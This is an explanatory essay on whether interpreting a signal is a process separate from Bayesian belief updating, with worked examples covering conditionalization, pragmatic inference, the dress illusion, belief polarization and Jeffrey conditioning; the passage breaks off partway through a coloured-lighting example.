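# Interpretation and belief updating: is interpreting a separate process in an agent?

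## From an observation to a change of belief

To interpret something is to take it to mean something. A listener interprets a sentence, a doctor interprets a shadow on a scan, and a person may interpret a friend's silence or her own behaviour from ten years ago. An agent updates its beliefs when it changes them after learning something new. The two usually go together. A doctor who takes the shadow for a tumour also becomes more confident that the patient is ill. It is not obvious whether interpreting and updating are one process or two. The standard theory of updating, Bayesian epistemology, has exact rules for revising beliefs and no separate rule for interpreting. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think it doesn't need one, because interpreting is already a case of following those rules. Others think that the rules apply only after an agent has interpreted what it observes, or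 that they leave out something important about interpreting.

A signal is what reaches the agent before the agent gives it any meaning, such as a sound, a printed sentence or a stretch of someone's behaviour. A reading is the content that the agent gives to the signal, which can be false, and interpretation is the process that produces the reading. Machamer (2010), in *Some Cogitations on Interpretations*, pointed out that the word "interpretation" covers both the process and its result, and that some of what is true of the process, for instance that it is slow or unconscious, makes no sense when said of the result.

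### Credence, evidence and conditionalization

Bayesian epistemologists measure the strength of a belief with a number between 0 and 1, called a credence. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that a friend will come to dinner is 60% confident that she will. An agent assigns credences to a list of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true. These credences must add up to 1, and the credence in any proposition must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. This requirement, which philosophers call probabilism, applies to an agent's beliefs at a single moment.

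A further norm, conditionalization, concerns change over time. It applies when the agent acquires evidence, and "evidence" has a narrow sense here: a proposition E that the agent has just learned, and that exhausts what the agent has just learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the procedure into simple steps. The agent drops its credence in every possibility incompatible with E to zero, and then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. If the agent was twice as confident in one surviving possibility as in another, it stays twice as confident, because E is true in both and gives no reason to favour either. As a formula, for any proposition A:

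new credence in A = old credence in (A and E) ÷ old credence in E

The right-hand side is the agent's old credence in A *given* E.

In practice it is often easier to start from the likelihood of a hypothesis, which is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' theorem relates this to how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence. It implies that the new odds between two rival hypotheses equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods. Evidence four times as probable under one hypothesis as under its rival multiplies the odds in favor of the first by four, and evidence equally probable under both leaves them unchanged.

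Part of the case for these norms comes from betting. Suppose someone's credence is 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. If she buys a $100 bet on each at prices that match her credences, she pays $75 and $30. Exactly one bet pays out, so she loses $5 whatever happens. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* reports a related argument by the philosopher David Lewis, who constructed a sure loss for anyone who predictably revises credences in some way other than conditionalizing. Since a sensible person can refuse the bets, most Bayesians treat the sure loss as a symptom of beliefs that fit together badly, rather than a forecast about gamblers. Lewis's argument concerns an agent who learns that some proposition is true and nothing else. It doesn't address how a noise or a mark on a screen comes to count as learning that proposition.

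### One word with two readings

Suppose that a man invites a friend to dinner and she texts back "fine". Before the reply, his credence that she is willing to come was 0.6. He can read the word as assent or as annoyance. He thinks that if she is willing, the probability that she is assenting is 0.8 and the probability that she is annoyed is 0.2; if she is unwilling, the figures are the other way round. He also thinks that she would be equally likely to write "fine" in either mood, whether or not she is willing. Multiplying these figures gives his credence in each combination:

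| | Assent | Annoyance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Unwilling | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

If he keeps both readings open, his evidence is only that she wrote "fine". The word is equally probable in all four cells, so conditionalizing on it doesn't change their proportions, and his credence that she is willing stays at 0.6.

If he commits to assent, he treats "she assented" as his evidence. He sets the annoyance column to zero and divides the assent column by its total, so the probability that she is willing becomes 0.48 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.86. In odds, he began at 3 to 2. Assent is four times as probable from a willing friend as from an unwilling one, so he ends at 6 to 1. If he commits to annoyance instead, the same steps give 0.12 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.27.

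With the same rule, the same prior credences and the same word, he can arrive at 0.6, 0.86 or 0.27. The arithmetic is correct each time, and the results differ only because he enters a different proposition as evidence. He could have worked out beforehand that the results of committing to each reading, weighted by the readings' probabilities, average to exactly 0.6. So committing to either reading moves his credence a long way (26 points up or 33 down) because of a word that, by his own estimate, has no bearing on whether she is willing.

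A Bayesian would say that the man should keep both readings open and include what he knows about his friend's habits in the likelihoods. If he thinks she writes "fine" twice as often when annoyed as when assenting, the first row of the table gets a weight of 0.48 + 0.24 and the second a weight of 0.08 + 0.64. These are equal, so his credence falls to 0.5 without his settling on either reading. On this account, his interpreting is just part of the calculation. A critic can reply that the table's two readings were there before the text message arrived. The table leaves out resignation, irony and hurried typing, and the calculation has no step that would add them.

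### A sketch of a general theory

*Desiderata for the (Possible) General Theory of Interpretation*, a short sketch dated 2 May 2025, groups cases of this kind together and gives each a few sentences. It opens with the conjecture that something like a general theory of interpretation might be a necessary part of explaining how minds work.

The plainest case of interpretation is observation. An agent that builds a model of the world from its observations has to take them to mean something about the world, even when nobody sent them as messages. Agents also interpret each other, as when Alice sees Bob do something and attributes his behaviour to beliefs, desires and habits. People interpret themselves too, and the note's author thinks they have some freedom in how they do it. The author also suggests that an agent sometimes meets something so new that ordinary uncertainty doesn't explain why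 it is unclear whether the thing is good, and the agent still has to settle on an interpretation. Finally, in an ontological crisis, an agent has to carry its old beliefs over into a new set of concepts.

*Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, by the blogger tsvibt (2022), presents the hypothesis that people look back at their own behaviour, which had many scattered causes, ask what a coherent agent would have been trying to achieve by it, and then adopt the answer as a goal. For example, someone who once put up a small sign for a cause might conclude that the cause matters to him and agree to a larger sign. tsvibt concedes that other explanations fit much of the same behaviour, and leaves open how a person selects one interpretation of the past from the many that would fit. If this hypothesis is right, interpreting past behaviour does more than describe it, because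 the interpretation also shapes what the person does next.

The note gives two replies, both of which it calls glib, to the obvious objection that all of this is "just rearrangement of probabilities" by an agent that has received some evidence. The first is that a great deal happens between the arrival of evidence and the final update, including interpretation, and that this is worth studying. The second is that probabilism will probably prove inadequate as a foundation for a theory of intelligence or agency, whether as a description of minds, a standard for them or a modelling tool.

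These replies differ considerably in strength. A committed Bayesian could accept that the steps between signal and update deserve study without giving up any part of his view. The doubt about probabilism is a real challenge, but the author states it as an expectation and offers no argument for it. The author also remarks that anyone who calls something "just" a rearrangement of probabilities is himself interpreting the problem as one not worth considering. That may be so, but the objector can agree that he is interpreting and still hold that interpreting is a kind of updating.

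### What "a distinct process" can mean

Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean when they call interpretation a separate process from updating. They could be making at least three claims, and an argument for one may not support the others.

One claim is that the norms of updating do not cover interpretation. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives this claim some support, because it divides the effect of evidence into two stages. First the agent becomes certain of E, without any inference. Then it updates on E by the rule of conditionalization. In the dinner example, a Bayesian can at least criticise the man for taking "she assented" as his evidence, since that is more than he learned. "She wrote 'fine'" would be safer, but it is also an interpretation of marks on a screen, and he did not reach it by conditionalizing.

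Beliefs can change when no new signal arrives. In 1915 Einstein worked out that his new theory of general relativity entailed an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for at least fifty years, and he rightly became more confident in the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conditionalizing on something already certain changes nothing, so on the usual reading of the rule Einstein's confidence should have stayed the same. The case shows that this simple rule misses some reasonable changes of belief. It is weaker evidence about interpretation, because Einstein gained a derivation, and one could treat the case as a problem about learning logical facts.

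A different claim is that a mind carries out interpretation as a separate step. This is a claim about psychology, and it could be true even if the Bayesian norms covered everything. The vision scientist David Marr (1982) distinguished what a system computes, and why, from how it computes it. He argued that to understand a cash register, we should first ask what it computes and why. It computes addition, because our rules for combining prices, such as that buying nothing costs nothing and that the order of the goods makes no difference, define addition. The register may represent numbers in Arabic or binary notation, and for either notation several procedures give the right total. Marr put what physically carries out the procedure, whether wires and transistors or a child with a pencil, at a further level.

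The same holds for the man with the text message. If he ends at 0.6, he may have weighed the whole table at once, or he may have imagined the friend agreeing, then imagined her annoyed, worked out where each would leave him and averaged the results. He went through separate readings only in the second case, though the final number is the same in both. If he ends at 0.86, he has computed something else. Marr also noted that different procedures tend to fail in different ways when they lack information or reach the limits of their performance, so an experimenter who wants to know whether people interpret in a separate step should look closely at their errors.

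Bayesian modellers of the mind mostly choose to leave open whether interpreting is a separate process. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, quote three leading modellers who make "no commitment concerning how the cognitive system actually attempts to solve" its problem. Bechtel and Shagrir add that Marr wanted to identify the function a system actually computes, whereas Bayesian modellers describe the function it should compute and assume that the mind comes close. A Bayesian model can therefore predict people's judgements well even if the mind interprets in a separate step, which may be how it comes close to that function.

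Whether there is such a step also depends on how broadly one uses the word "interpretation". According to Machamer, Wittgenstein and the philosopher of science N. R. Hanson used it only when someone consciously puzzles over an object. In that sense, a person who recognises a friend at close range interprets nothing. Machamer includes unconscious processing, so far more counts as interpretation on his usage.

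The most modest claim is that interpretation deserves study even if it always results in a belief update. The note's author makes this claim in reply to the objector. Similarly, Machamer holds that interpreting is worth examining in the abstract, even though it involves various neural, cognitive and social mechanisms and isn't a single kind of process. One of Marr's examples supports them. The Necker cube is a line drawing that people see as a cube facing one way and then, suddenly, the other. Part of the explanation must be a network in the brain with two stable states. Marr thought that few people would be satisfied with an account that stopped there and didn't mention the two cubes that one can see in the drawing. The explanation should therefore include both readings, whatever rule governs the choice between them.

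### Four views

The literature contains four broad views. The first, which Goodman and Frank present in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), is that interpretation is itself probabilistic inference, in which a listener uses Bayes' rule to infer what a speaker meant from the speaker's choice of words. The second is that updating needs an input it cannot supply, because an agent can revise its credences by rule only after experience has made some proposition certain or has shifted some credence directly. The third, more psychological view is that minds with limited time and memory settle on one reading first and then update on it, even where an ideal reasoner would keep several open. The fourth has roots in hermeneutics, the tradition about understanding that runs from Wilhelm Dilthey to Hans-Georg Gadamer. On this view, to interpret is to take something *as*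 something, and an agent can have credences only about what it has already interpreted in this sense.

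## The view that interpretation is probabilistic inference

For a Bayesian, the meaning of a signal can be one more thing that an agent is unsure about. The man with the text message doesn't know whether his friend is willing to come to dinner, and he doesn't know whether her "fine" expresses assent or annoyance. He can hold credences about both and let the word change both at once. Statisticians use the term "latent variable" for an unknown like her mood, which nobody observes directly but which helps to explain what people do observe. If H is a hypothesis about the world, s is the signal and M is a possible meaning of s, then:

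P(H given s) ∝ P(H) × Σ [P(M given H) × P(s given M)], summing over every M

P(H) is the credence in the hypothesis before the signal arrives. P(M given H) is the probability that the sender means M if H is true. In the example, a willing friend has a 0.8 probability of assenting. P(s given M) is the probability that someone who means M sends this signal, so it depends on the sender's habits of expression. Multiplying these last two probabilities for each possible M and adding up the products gives the probability of the signal if H is true. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the man does the calculation for each hypothesis and then scales the results to add up to 1. The formula assumes that H affects the signal only through M. If a willing friend and an unwilling one choose different words even when they mean the same thing, he needs P(s given M and H) instead.

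If his friend writes "fine" twice as often when annoyed as when assenting, the formula again lowers his credence that she is willing from 0.6 to 0.5. The same figures raise his credence that she is annoyed from 0.44 to 0.61, which gives him a graded reading of the word. His credence that she is willing would be 0.86 if he were sure she was assenting and 0.27 if he were sure she was annoyed. Weighting these by 0.39 and 0.61 gives 0.5 again. On this view, interpreting is the part of updating that concerns M and needs no separate rule.

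### Working out what a speaker means

The man based his figures for P(s given M) on what he knew about his friend. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, derived such figures from the general assumption that speakers choose words that are informative in their context. Their model is the basic version of the rational speech act framework. According to *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021), listeners in this framework interpret utterances by reasoning about how speakers produce them, and speakers choose utterances by reasoning about how listeners will interpret them. The basic model stops this regress after three layers: a literal listener, a speaker who anticipates the literal listener, and a pragmatic listener who reasons about that speaker.

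Suppose that a blue square, a blue circle and a green square lie on a table, and the speaker may use only one word to pick out an object. A literal listener who hears "blue" rules out the green square and divides his credence equally between the other two. The speaker therefore prefers words that apply to few objects. She chooses among the words that are true of her object with probabilities proportional to 1 divided by the number of objects each word fits. For the blue circle, "blue" gets a weight of 1/2 and "circle" a weight of 1. After scaling, her probabilities are:

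| Object she means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The pragmatic listener hears "blue" and applies Bayes' theorem to the first column of probabilities. If he thought each object equally likely beforehand, the odds of the blue square against the blue circle are now 1/2 to 1/3, or 3 to 2, so he gives 0.6 to the blue square and 0.4 to the blue circle. He favors the square because someone who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

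Frank and Goodman derive the speaker's rule from decision theory. A word's utility is the logarithm of the credence that a literal listener would give to the intended object, and the speaker chooses words with probabilities proportional to e raised to α times that utility. They set α to 1, which yields the table above. The larger α is, the more strongly the speaker favours informative words. With α at 2, the listener's credence in the blue square would be 0.71. With α at 0, the speaker picks any true word at random, and the listener's credence stays at 0.5.

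Frank and Goodman tested the model online with 745 people, each of whom completed one trial. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group saw a word and bet on which object the speaker meant. A third group knew only that the speaker had used an unfamiliar word, and also bet on the object. The third group's bets measured how much each object stood out, and Frank and Goodman used them as the listener's prior credences. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the first group's bets and at 0.99 with the second group's. The second correlation was still 0.87 after they removed predictions of 0% and 100%, which arise when a word rules an object out or fits only that object.

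These figures are less impressive than they look. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, pointed out that listeners could single out an object by reasoning about the speaker in only about 17% of the original displays. In about a third, the word fitted just one object, and in about 40%, reasoning could not resolve the ambiguity. They ran a larger version of the experiment, with 3,374 participants, and compared the rational speech act model with a literal listener, which uses only the word's dictionary meaning and the prior. The rational speech act model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.87, but the literal listener's did at least as well. Speakers behaved largely as the model assumes. In the critical displays, they chose the more informative word at least 90% of the time when one was clearly more informative, but listeners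 rarely took advantage of this.

Sikos and colleagues also discuss an earlier replication that used only the critical displays, such as a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. Either "green" or "circle" should lead a pragmatic listener to favour the green circle. When people couldn't understand the word, 12% chose the green circle and 58% chose the blue one. Of those who saw "green", 64% chose the green circle, but only 35% of those who saw "circle" did. Sikos and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the blue circle's standing out. Given the baseline preference for the blue circle, however, a literal listener who saw "circle" would have chosen the green circle just 17% of the time, and the basic rational speech act model predicts 24%. So people leaned towards the pragmatic answer here too, even though most chose the blue circle.

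The success of the simpler literal listener model counts against a particular account of the likelihoods, but not against the view that interpretation is inference, since a literal listener also combines a prior with a likelihood. The experiments show that a good overall fit is weak evidence about how people interpret, because two quite different accounts of the listener can fit the same answers.

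### Perception and "the dress"

Seeing raises a similar problem, because the light that reaches the eye from an object depends on both the object's surface and the light that falls on it. A white dress in bluish shadow and a blue dress in yellowish lamplight can send much the same light to the eye. Many scientists conclude that perception is inference, because the brain has to work back from the effects on the senses to their causes and can do so only by drawing on expectations about the world.

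In February 2015 a photograph of a dress spread around the internet because people disagreed about its colours. The dress was black and blue, but many people saw it as white and gold. Wallisch (2017), in *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation*, surveyed 13,417 people in two runs a year apart. In the first run, 59% reported white and gold, and 27% reported black and blue. Wallisch expected the answers to depend on the lighting people assumed. Shadows are bluish, so someone who takes the dress to be in shadow should discount some of the blue and see a yellower dress. People who believed the dress was in shadow did report white and gold more often, and the share who did so varied with this belief by about 20% in the first run and 40% in the second. Live Science's *Remember 'The Dress'?* reports that four out of five people who assumed a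 shadow saw white and gold.

These people reported the colours and the lighting from memory in the same survey, so some of them may have seen a white dress first and then concluded that it must have been in shadow. Another of Wallisch's results is harder to explain this way. Early risers, who have presumably spent more of their lives in bluish daylight, reported white and gold more often than people who stay up late under yellowish lamps. The late risers were also more likely to think that the dress was under artificial light. The colours people saw in the dress can't have determined when they get up, though the time they get up is only a rough guide to the light they have lived in.

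Laboratory work supports the link with lighting. In *Differences in illumination estimation in #thedress*, Toscani, Gegenfurtner and Doerschner (2017) inserted a sphere into the photograph and asked people to adjust it until it looked like a white sphere in the scene. When the sphere was in the foreground, people who saw the dress as white tended to make the sphere bluer than people who saw the dress as blue did, as expected if they assumed the light there was bluer. In *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"*, Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017) also found that the colours people see depend on their assumptions about the lighting, and describe this process as unconscious inference.

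If this is right, a viewer interprets the photograph by the same kind of calculation that the man uses for the text message, but with the lighting as an additional unknown. However, the man can end with a credence of 0.61 that his friend is annoyed, whereas most viewers see just one pair of colours. Only about 1% of Wallisch's participants reported colours that switched or were ambiguous. Bayes' rule gives a spread of credences, so the account needs another rule to turn that spread into a single percept.

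### Inference or control

The philosopher Michael Anderson accepts that the brain may use Bayes' theorem but denies that it must therefore be testing hypotheses. *Of Bayes and Bullets* gives the example of computers that aim artillery, which use the theorem to adjust their settings and hit the target but don't believe anything. Anderson grants that a doctor who uses the theorem to revise a diagnosis is revising a belief. But when a mechanism inside the brain follows the same mathematics, he thinks it is an open question whether the mechanism represents beliefs about the world or just adjusts the settings of a control system.

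Anderson's main opponent is Jakob Hohwy, who defends a cognitivist version of predictive processing. According to predictive processing, higher levels of the brain constantly predict the activity of lower ones, which send back only the errors. Hohwy takes the predictions to be hypotheses about the causes of what we sense. Anderson replies that the mechanism doesn't require this. Each level predicts the activity of the level below it, so if it represents whatever it predicts, it represents that level, not the outside world. Hohwy compares the brain to someone alone in a dark, sealed house, trying to work out what is tapping on the wall. Anderson finds the comparison misleading because animals move. As a person walks around a chair, the changing view contains far more information about its shape than a single retinal image, and this may leave little for inference to add.

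Anderson also draws on the psychologist William Warren, who discusses the larva of the water beetle. The larva's prey floats on the surface and light usually comes from above, so an eye spot with a circuit that steers the larva towards light helps it feed. This visual system works because the assumption that light comes from above is true of the pond, and the larva doesn't need to represent that assumption. Anderson thinks the main function of perception is to keep an animal in contact with opportunities for action, such as a path it can walk along, and that Bayesian updating helps the animal direct its behaviour towards them.

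The dress doesn't settle this dispute. Because it is a photograph, viewers can't walk around the dress or carry it to the window, so they lack the sort of information that Anderson emphasises. Hohwy can say that the case exposes inferences that go unnoticed when viewers have more information, while Anderson can say that years of daylight or lamplight have tuned people's visual systems differently, without giving them a hypothesis about the lighting. Part of Anderson's case also rests on his conviction that Hohwy's account cuts the mind off from the world, and he acknowledges that he assumes, rather than argues, that any theory with this consequence is mistaken. His artillery example is more persuasive. It shows that a system's good fit with Bayes' rule doesn't establish that the system takes anything to mean something. This objection applies only to the step from the mathematics to a claim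 about what brains do, not to the Bayesian norms themselves.

### How the same evidence can drive people apart

People often interpret the same evidence in opposite ways, which can seem to prove that interpretation is a separate process that interferes with updating. In a 1979 study, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty summaries of two fictional studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups became more confident in their existing views. Many psychologists regard such polarization as plainly irrational.

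Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that two people who follow Bayes' rule perfectly can move in opposite directions after seeing the same data. They use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows from each variable to the variables that depend on it. In the simplest network, a single arrow runs from a hypothesis to the data. Two people who agree on how probable the data are under each hypothesis must then move in the same direction, because they multiply their odds by the same ratio. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions if something else also affects the data. In the paper's example, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so the same board makes Alice more confident in Smith and Bob more confident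 in Jones.

For the death penalty study, Jern and colleagues propose a network in which two arrows run into the result of a study. One comes from whether the death penalty really deters crime, and the other from what most experts believe about it. If the experts are right, a study gives the correct result with probability 0.9. If they are wrong, their bias interferes and a study is equally likely to come out either way. Alice has a credence of 0.8 that the death penalty deters crime and 0.2 that most experts agree with her. Bob has a credence of 0.2 that it deters crime and 0.8 that most experts think it does. So each of them expects to disagree with the experts. The last column gives the probability of a study against deterrence followed by a study in favour:

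| Does it deter? | Experts' view | Alice's prior | Bob's prior | Probability of the two results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Yes | No | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| No | Yes | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| No | No | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Multiplying each prior by the last column and scaling the results raises Alice from 0.80 to 0.88 and lowers Bob from 0.20 to 0.12. Conflicting studies are more likely when the experts are wrong, and Alice thinks that if they are wrong, the death penalty probably works, while Bob thinks it probably doesn't. The intermediate steps are also sensible. The negative study alone lowers Alice to 0.67 and Bob to 0.07, and the positive study then raises them to 0.88 and 0.12.

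In general, polarization is possible only if some background belief can affect the data by a route that bypasses the hypothesis. When Jern and colleagues assigned random probabilities to networks that allow polarization, about 5% to 12% of the trials produced it, so it isn't a freak result. They don't claim that the people in the 1979 study reasoned this way, only that the study's results can't rule it out.

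Jern and colleagues tested whether people ever do by giving 417 participants a medical puzzle. A patient had one of four invented diseases, divided into two classes, and a chart showed how common each disease was. Participants judged the class, saw two conflicting test results and judged again. In one condition, the tests pointed to a common disease in the class that participants favoured and a rare disease in the other class. A Bayesian would dismiss the result pointing to the rare disease as a probable error and become more confident. When the experimenters pointed out that the tests couldn't both be right, 43% of participants became more confident, compared with 22% in a control condition where the tests named only the two classes. Without that prompt, participants in the first condition were still more likely than the controls to gain confidence, but their most common response, at 40%,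 was to lose it. Participants' background beliefs changed how they used the evidence in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but many of them didn't follow the rule.

The Bayesian account doesn't justify every way of interpreting evidence. Jern and colleagues note that a gambler can't be following Bayes' rule if every spin of a roulette wheel, whatever the colour, makes him more convinced that the wheel favours red. Someone who decides that an unwelcome study is probably wrong and then treats it as certainly wrong also breaks the rule. This shortcut is close to what the economists Fryer, Harms and Jackson call double updating.

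### When more evidence doesn't help

Even a large amount of evidence may not bring Alice and Bob to agree. Suppose hundreds more studies appear, half favouring each side. Both become nearly certain that the experts are wrong, since studies split evenly only in that case. But an even split is just as probable if the death penalty works and the experts deny it as if it fails and they affirm it. The odds between these two possibilities therefore stay at 16 to 1 for Alice (0.64 to 0.04) and 1 to 16 for Bob, and their credences that the death penalty works approach 0.94 and 0.06.

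Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning*, proved a much more general result of this kind. Earlier theorems had shown that, under mild conditions, agents who see the same infinite series of signals come to agree if they know how probable each signal is under each hypothesis. The 2016 paper drops this assumption. Its agents instead have credences about how the signals relate to the truth, which can differ between agents.

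Such agents can learn from a long series of signals how often each signal occurs, but they may not learn what that frequency means. If 70% of the signals favour A, perhaps A is true and the signals are fairly reliable, or B is true and the signals are misleading. Both explanations fit the frequency, so more signals at the same rate don't help the agents choose between them, and they have to rely on how plausible they found each explanation at the start. Even agents who begin almost certain how to read the signals can end up with very different credences in A. If the frequency surprises them, it was very improbable on either hypothesis, and their final odds depend on the ratio of two tiny probabilities, which may be quite different for each agent. In other cases the disagreement does disappear as the initial uncertainty is made smaller, depending on how quickly the agents' credences fall for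 readings further from the one they expect.

This supports the view that interpretation is inference, because it explains how lasting disagreement about the meaning of evidence can arise without any process besides updating. It also makes the view less reassuring, because an agent can treat meaning as an unknown, follow the rule without error and see unlimited evidence, and still never arrive at the right reading.

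### Where the possible meanings come from

The objection to the man's table, that somebody had filled in the possible readings in advance, applies to the other examples too. Frank and Goodman's listener already knows which objects the word "blue" fits and which other words the speaker could have used. Alice and Bob already suspect that researchers may be biased. A critic can say that the difficult part of interpretation is coming up with these possibilities, and that Bayes' rule applies only afterwards.

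Bayesians reply that an agent can be uncertain about these things as well. In a hierarchical model, the agent has credences about the likelihoods themselves, or about the meanings of words, and revises them by the same rule. *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents* (Smith, Goodman and Frank, 2013) describes a model in which learners work out the literal meanings of words through pragmatic inferences about how people use them. Suppose a language has one word for "blue" and one for "circle", and a learner knows that "dax" is one of them, but not which. In front of the blue square, the blue circle and the green square, a speaker says "dax" and points at the blue circle. Both meanings fit, but by Frank and Goodman's rule, a speaker who means the blue circle uses the word for "circle" with probability 2/3 and the word for "blue" with probability 1/3. If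 the learner began with equal credences, reasoning about the speaker's choice of word raises her credence that "dax" means "circle" to 2/3.

An agent can also be unsure which variables affect which, and learn that from data. Suppose Alice isn't sure whether expert bias exists. If it doesn't, and every study is right with probability 0.9, the two conflicting results have a probability of 0.09. If the network with bias is correct, Alice's figures give them a probability of about 0.20. The results therefore more than double the odds that bias exists. The same is true with Bob's figures, so if he and Alice started out disagreeing about how to interpret the studies, the results bring them closer on that question, even while pushing them further apart about the death penalty.

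This is a good answer to the charge that Bayesians must take the likelihoods for granted. It doesn't fully explain where the possibilities come from, because the higher level of the model needs its own list of possibilities. If the speaker next says "dax" while pointing at the green square, both of the learner's hypotheses give this a probability of zero, so conditionalization would require her to divide by zero. She could have reserved some credence for "some other meaning", but then she would need to know how probable the remark is if the word means something she hasn't thought of. The calculation also starts only once she has heard the sound as the word "dax" and taken the speaker's outstretched arm to be pointing at an object.

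## The view that updating needs an input it cannot supply

Conditionalization determines what an agent should believe once she has learned a proposition E, but not which proposition she learns from an experience. Some philosophers think that something must settle this before she updates, and that no updating rule can do so.

In *Imaginary Foundations*, Schwarz (2018) illustrates the difficulty with an example in which he looks out of his window and it seems to be raining. He can't conditionalize on "it is raining", because that would make him certain of it, and his experience doesn't rule out that someone is shooting a film scene in the street. Conditionalizing on "it looks as if it is raining" seems safer. Empiricist philosophers once hoped to base all knowledge of the world on such reports, but people can be wrong about how things appear to them, and it is hard to see how everything else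 they know could follow from these reports.

### Learning without certainty

In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that experience can change an agent's credences without making her certain of anything. In his best-known example, someone glimpses a tablecloth in a badly lit room. As Schwarz retells it, the glimpse may leave her with a credence of 0.6 that the cloth is green and 0.4 that it is blue. She doesn't infer these figures from another proposition she has learned.

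Konek, in *The Art of Learning*, gives a more realistic case. A histopathologist looks at stained cells through a microscope and becomes 80% confident that they show a particular carcinoma. Her training makes her sensitive to specific features of the cells, but she may be unable to say which, and she may have no credences about them, which would leave her with nothing to conditionalize on.

Jeffrey's rule, which philosophers call Jeffrey conditioning, spreads a shift of this sort to the agent's other beliefs. If an experience changes her credences in a set of alternatives E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true, then for any proposition A:

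new credence in A = Σ [old credence in A given Eᵢ × new credence in Eᵢ], summing over the alternatives

Suppose the woman began with a credence of 0.3 in green and 0.7 in blue. She thinks a green cloth would be linen with probability 0.9 and a blue one with probability 0.2. Before the glimpse, her credence in linen was 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.41. Afterwards it was 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. If she had become certain that the cloth was green, the formula would have given 0.9, just as conditionalization does.

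She keeps the figures 0.9 and 0.2 fixed. Rigidity is the condition that credences given each alternative stay the same. It is reasonable if the glimpse is evidence about the fabric only through the colour. If she also noticed a coarse weave, she should change both figures, and the formula no longer applies to the two colours alone.

Anyone whose credences obey the probability rules and stay rigid automatically satisfies Jeffrey's formula. Schwarz concludes that the formula adds very little to probabilism. The formula takes the 0.6 as given and doesn't restrict what the figure may be. Rudolf Carnap raised this worry in letters to Jeffrey in 1957. He had considered a similar rule and dropped it because he couldn't solve the input problem of how an experience, together with the agent's earlier credences, determines the new figures.

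### A fixed strength for each experience

The same glimpse shouldn't leave everyone at 0.6. Someone who already had good reason to think the cloth was green should end up more confident than someone who didn't. In 1978 Hartry Field suggested that an experience fixes the size of the push it gives to a credence, and not the credence that results. He represented the push with a number α, which is positive if the experience favours E, negative if it counts against E and zero if it does neither:

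new credence in E = P(E)e^α ÷ [P(E)e^α + P(not-E)e^(−α)]

The formula multiplies the odds on E by e raised to the power 2α. The glimpse raised the woman's odds on green from 3/7 to 3/2, a factor of 3.5, so α is about 0.63. Someone who began with a probability of 0.5 would go to 0.78 after the same glimpse. The order of experiences makes no difference, because the factors have the same product in either order.

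Two years later Daniel Garber objected that this makes it too easy to become certain. If the woman looks again from the same place in the same light, she has the same kind of experience, so her odds are multiplied by 3.5 again. Her credence in green rises from 0.6 to 0.84, then to 0.95 after a third look, and it passes 0.99 by the fifth. But she learns hardly anything from these repeated looks, though she would learn something by moving the cloth to the window.

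Schwarz draws the more general lesson that how much a glimpse should count depends on whether the agent has had one like it before, which her credences about the cloth may not record. Her credences would record this if she had a proposition for each type of experience and knew for certain which type she was having, but Jeffrey wanted to do without such propositions. The input could instead depend on her earlier experiences as well as her present credences. Schwarz finds this unattractive, because two agents with the same credences might then have to respond differently to the same experience.

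### Background beliefs and the order of learning

David Christensen argued in 1992 that an agent's background beliefs determine what an experience supports. Philosophers call this claim confirmational holism, and it is closely related to the idea that observation is theory-laden. In Konek's example, someone feels a tingling in her left arm and fears a heart attack. Whether the tingling should frighten her depends on what she believes about her health, the symptoms of heart attacks and how long she has been leaning on her elbow. Jeffrey's rule applies only after the tingling has raised her credence that she is having a heart attack, so it leaves out how these beliefs contributed.

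Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2009 that it doesn't work to let background beliefs determine the inputs and then apply Jeffrey's rule as before. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, explains the problem with a case about coloured lighting. Sabeen knows that a coin toss decided whether a cube is red or green, and she has a credence of 0.9 that the lighting in the room is normal. If it isn't, the room has a trick lamp that can make objects look any colour. The cube looks red. Then she looks up and sees the trick lamp.

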